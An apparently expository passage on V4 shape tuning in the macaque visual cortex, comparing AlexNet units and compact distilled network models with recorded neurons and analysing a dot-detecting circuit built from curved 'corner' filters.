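A curve detector for arches would respond to both the top of a disc and the underside of a bridge. But in Pasupathy and Connor's model, the first is a bulge at the top of an object and the second is a dent at the bottom, so a neuron tuned to one should not respond to the other. A unit that matches such a neuron has to respond differently depending on which side of the contour belongs to the object.

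### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the 362 images to AlexNet, which has 22,096 distinct units. They excluded the first layer from their comparison because its receptive fields were too small, along with units that responded to too few shapes. They fitted the same curvature model to the units and to 109 V4 neurons.

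Many units fitted the model as well as good V4 neurons did. The typical AlexNet unit beyond the first layer fitted slightly better than the typical neuron, but correcting for the randomness of neural responses reversed this difference. Training improved the fit. In a network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the best values in the trained network or in V4.

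Good fits alone proved misleading. The responses of unit 113 in the second layer correlated at 0.78 with a model that responds most to a sharp point at the upper left. But when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, while its relative responses to the different shapes changed almost completely. In photographs, it responded most strongly to lines at one orientation. The shapes with a point at the upper left happened to have long edges at that orientation.

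V4 neurons usually keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. Only AlexNet's last four layers matched or exceeded the typical V4 neuron's tolerance to these shifts. The best unit, in the second-to-last layer, had a correlation of 0.77 with the curvature model and a position score of 0.91. These came close to the best V4 score on each measure, 0.80 and 0.97.

Photographs showed more clearly what the V4-like units detect. In the third to fifth layers, several responded to parts of object outlines, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw or the pointed tops of wolf ears and steeples. Others detected whole circles. In the last layers, shape was only part of what the units responded to. For the most V4-like units in the final layer, the best photograph produced more than eight times the response of the best drawn shape, compared with about twice in the second to fourth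 layers.

Pospisil and colleagues also matched individual AlexNet units to neurons. The curvature model fitted 56 of the 109 neurons better and an AlexNet unit fitted the other 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons. For most neurons, the units explained much the same features of the responses as the curvature model. AlexNet units can therefore compute V4-like tuning from an image, whereas the curvature model needs someone to supply the outline.

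These tests cover only two properties of V4. Pospisil and colleagues suggest checking others, including whether the units ignore the false corners formed where one object covers another, as V4 neurons do.

A broader comparison also suggests that training matters. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 23 convolutional networks trained on different tasks to predict neural responses. Networks trained to classify images predicted V4 responses best, while the choice of task mattered less for V1. But each prediction combines many units, so it can be accurate even if no single unit resembles the neuron.

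### Compressing a model of V4

Another approach is to train a network on neurons' responses and then shrink it until people can interpret its connections. Cowley, Stan and colleagues did this for macaque V4 in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026). They compressed a model with 60 million parameters into models with about 12,000 each and comparable accuracy.

According to a 2023 preprint of the study, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, the researchers recorded V4 neurons in three monkeys and trained the large model on 44 sessions, with about 78,000 different images in total. The model passes each image through the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 trained to recognize objects. An ensemble of smaller networks then uses the resulting activity to predict each neuron's response, and the model averages their predictions.

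Between sessions, the researchers used the model to choose new images, including photographs on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. They also added "gaudy" images, in which every color value is either zero or the maximum, which produces very strong edges and colors.

The compression had two stages:

1. Distillation: the large model predicted responses to 12 million photographs, and a small network learned to reproduce them. It had five layers with 100 filters each.
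2. Pruning: the researchers removed filters that contributed little and retrained the rest, stopping when performance fell 5% below that of the large model.

They repeated this for each neuron. The typical compact model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model. The table gives the median share of each neuron's response variance that different models predicted on new images, corrected for noise.

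| Model | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 11% |
| ResNet-50 activity with a linear readout | 45% |
| Compact model | 55% |
| Large model | 60% |

Distillation was necessary because, as the first row shows, the recordings contained too few images to train even a small network. The large model could supply as many examples as needed.

Cowley and colleagues then used the compact models to choose images for later recording sessions. Photographs for which the models predicted strong responses made the neurons fire about 2.4 times as much as random photographs did, and images optimized from scratch about 2.5 times as much. Small changes to a photograph, averaging 4% of the brightness range, raised responses by 84% when designed to increase them and lowered responses by 33% when designed to decrease them. These are strong tests of tuning because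 a model that had only memorized ordinary photographs would probably fail them.

The compact models resembled each other in their first three layers, and most then narrowed sharply to a few filters in the fourth, which the researchers call "consolidation". To test whether all neurons could share the same early filters, they trained one model in which every neuron used the same first three layers. Ten filters per shared layer were enough to outperform ResNet-50, and the improvement leveled off at around 50 filters.

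This suggests that neurons with very different preferences can use the same small set of early filters, much as InceptionV1's line, corner and curve detectors all use the complex Gabor units. However, the compact models all learned from the same large model, which could explain some of their similarity. Because that large model receives its input from ResNet-50, the compact models are also not fully independent evidence that the brain and object-recognition networks arrive at the same features.

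The 2026 version reports that models of V1 and of the inferior temporal cortex also compress well. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports a similar result for V1. A model with two convolutional layers predicted 56% of the explainable variance in 166 monkey neurons, and one with four layers did no better. Two layers would be enough to combine oriented edges into a small corner or arc, but the accuracy figure doesn't show that the model does this.

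### A dot detector made from corners

Cowley and colleagues examined one compact model in detail because it responded most to three or four small dots, a preference that was easy to recognize. They also recorded real V4 neurons that behaved like dot detectors.

The model is selective for dot size, but it doesn't contain the dot-shaped filter one might expect, with a positive center and a negative surround. The researchers silenced its filters to find out which ones produced the selectivity. Silencing one filter in the fourth layer removed it, while no single filter in the third layer was essential. Silencing 40 of the 54 third-layer filters together had little effect. About ten accounted for most of the selectivity, and the researchers studied the six clearest.

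Four of the six filters excite the model. Each responds to one "corner" of the dot, the curved stretch at its upper left, upper right, lower left or lower right. Their weights shift the responses so that, for a small dot, all four fall at the same position and add up. The other two filters inhibit the model when they detect long edges.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this selects a size. The unit adds the corner responses that meet at one position, subtracts the response to long edges, and has a bias of −2.

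| Dot | Each corner response | Corners that meet | Long edges | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Small | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly. A large dot excites them fully, but its corners are too far apart for the responses to overlap. At normal contrast, the response to the large dot would stay below threshold even without inhibition, since 1 − 2 = −1. At triple contrast, it would be above threshold without inhibition (3 − 2 = 1) but below it with inhibition (3 − 3 − 2 = −2). Inhibition serves the same purpose here as in the hand-built corner and arch units.

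The excitatory part resembles the circle units in InceptionV1, which also combine differently oriented curves at positions around a center. The preference for several dots comes mainly from the fourth-layer filter, whose largest weights lie around its edge and so favor dots some distance apart.

This circuit describes exactly how the compact model computes its output, as silencing filters showed, but it is only a hypothesis about V4. The recordings tested only whether V4 neurons prefer the images that the models predicted, and a differently wired model might predict the same preferences.

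*Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares HMAX, which goes directly from oriented edges to shapes, with SparseShape, which computes curvature in between. On the shapes used for fitting, the median correlation with V4 responses was 0.72 for HMAX and 0.71 for SparseShape. On new shapes, it was 0.57 for HMAX and 0.60 for SparseShape. The standard shape test alone would hardly distinguish the two designs, but only SparseShape reproduced V4 neurons' sensitivity to a shape's position.

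Cowley and colleagues therefore propose tracing the connections of V4 neurons and disturbing their inputs. If a dot-selective neuron works like the compact model, blocking the inhibition it receives from long edges should make it respond more to large, high-contrast dots but hardly change its response to small ones.
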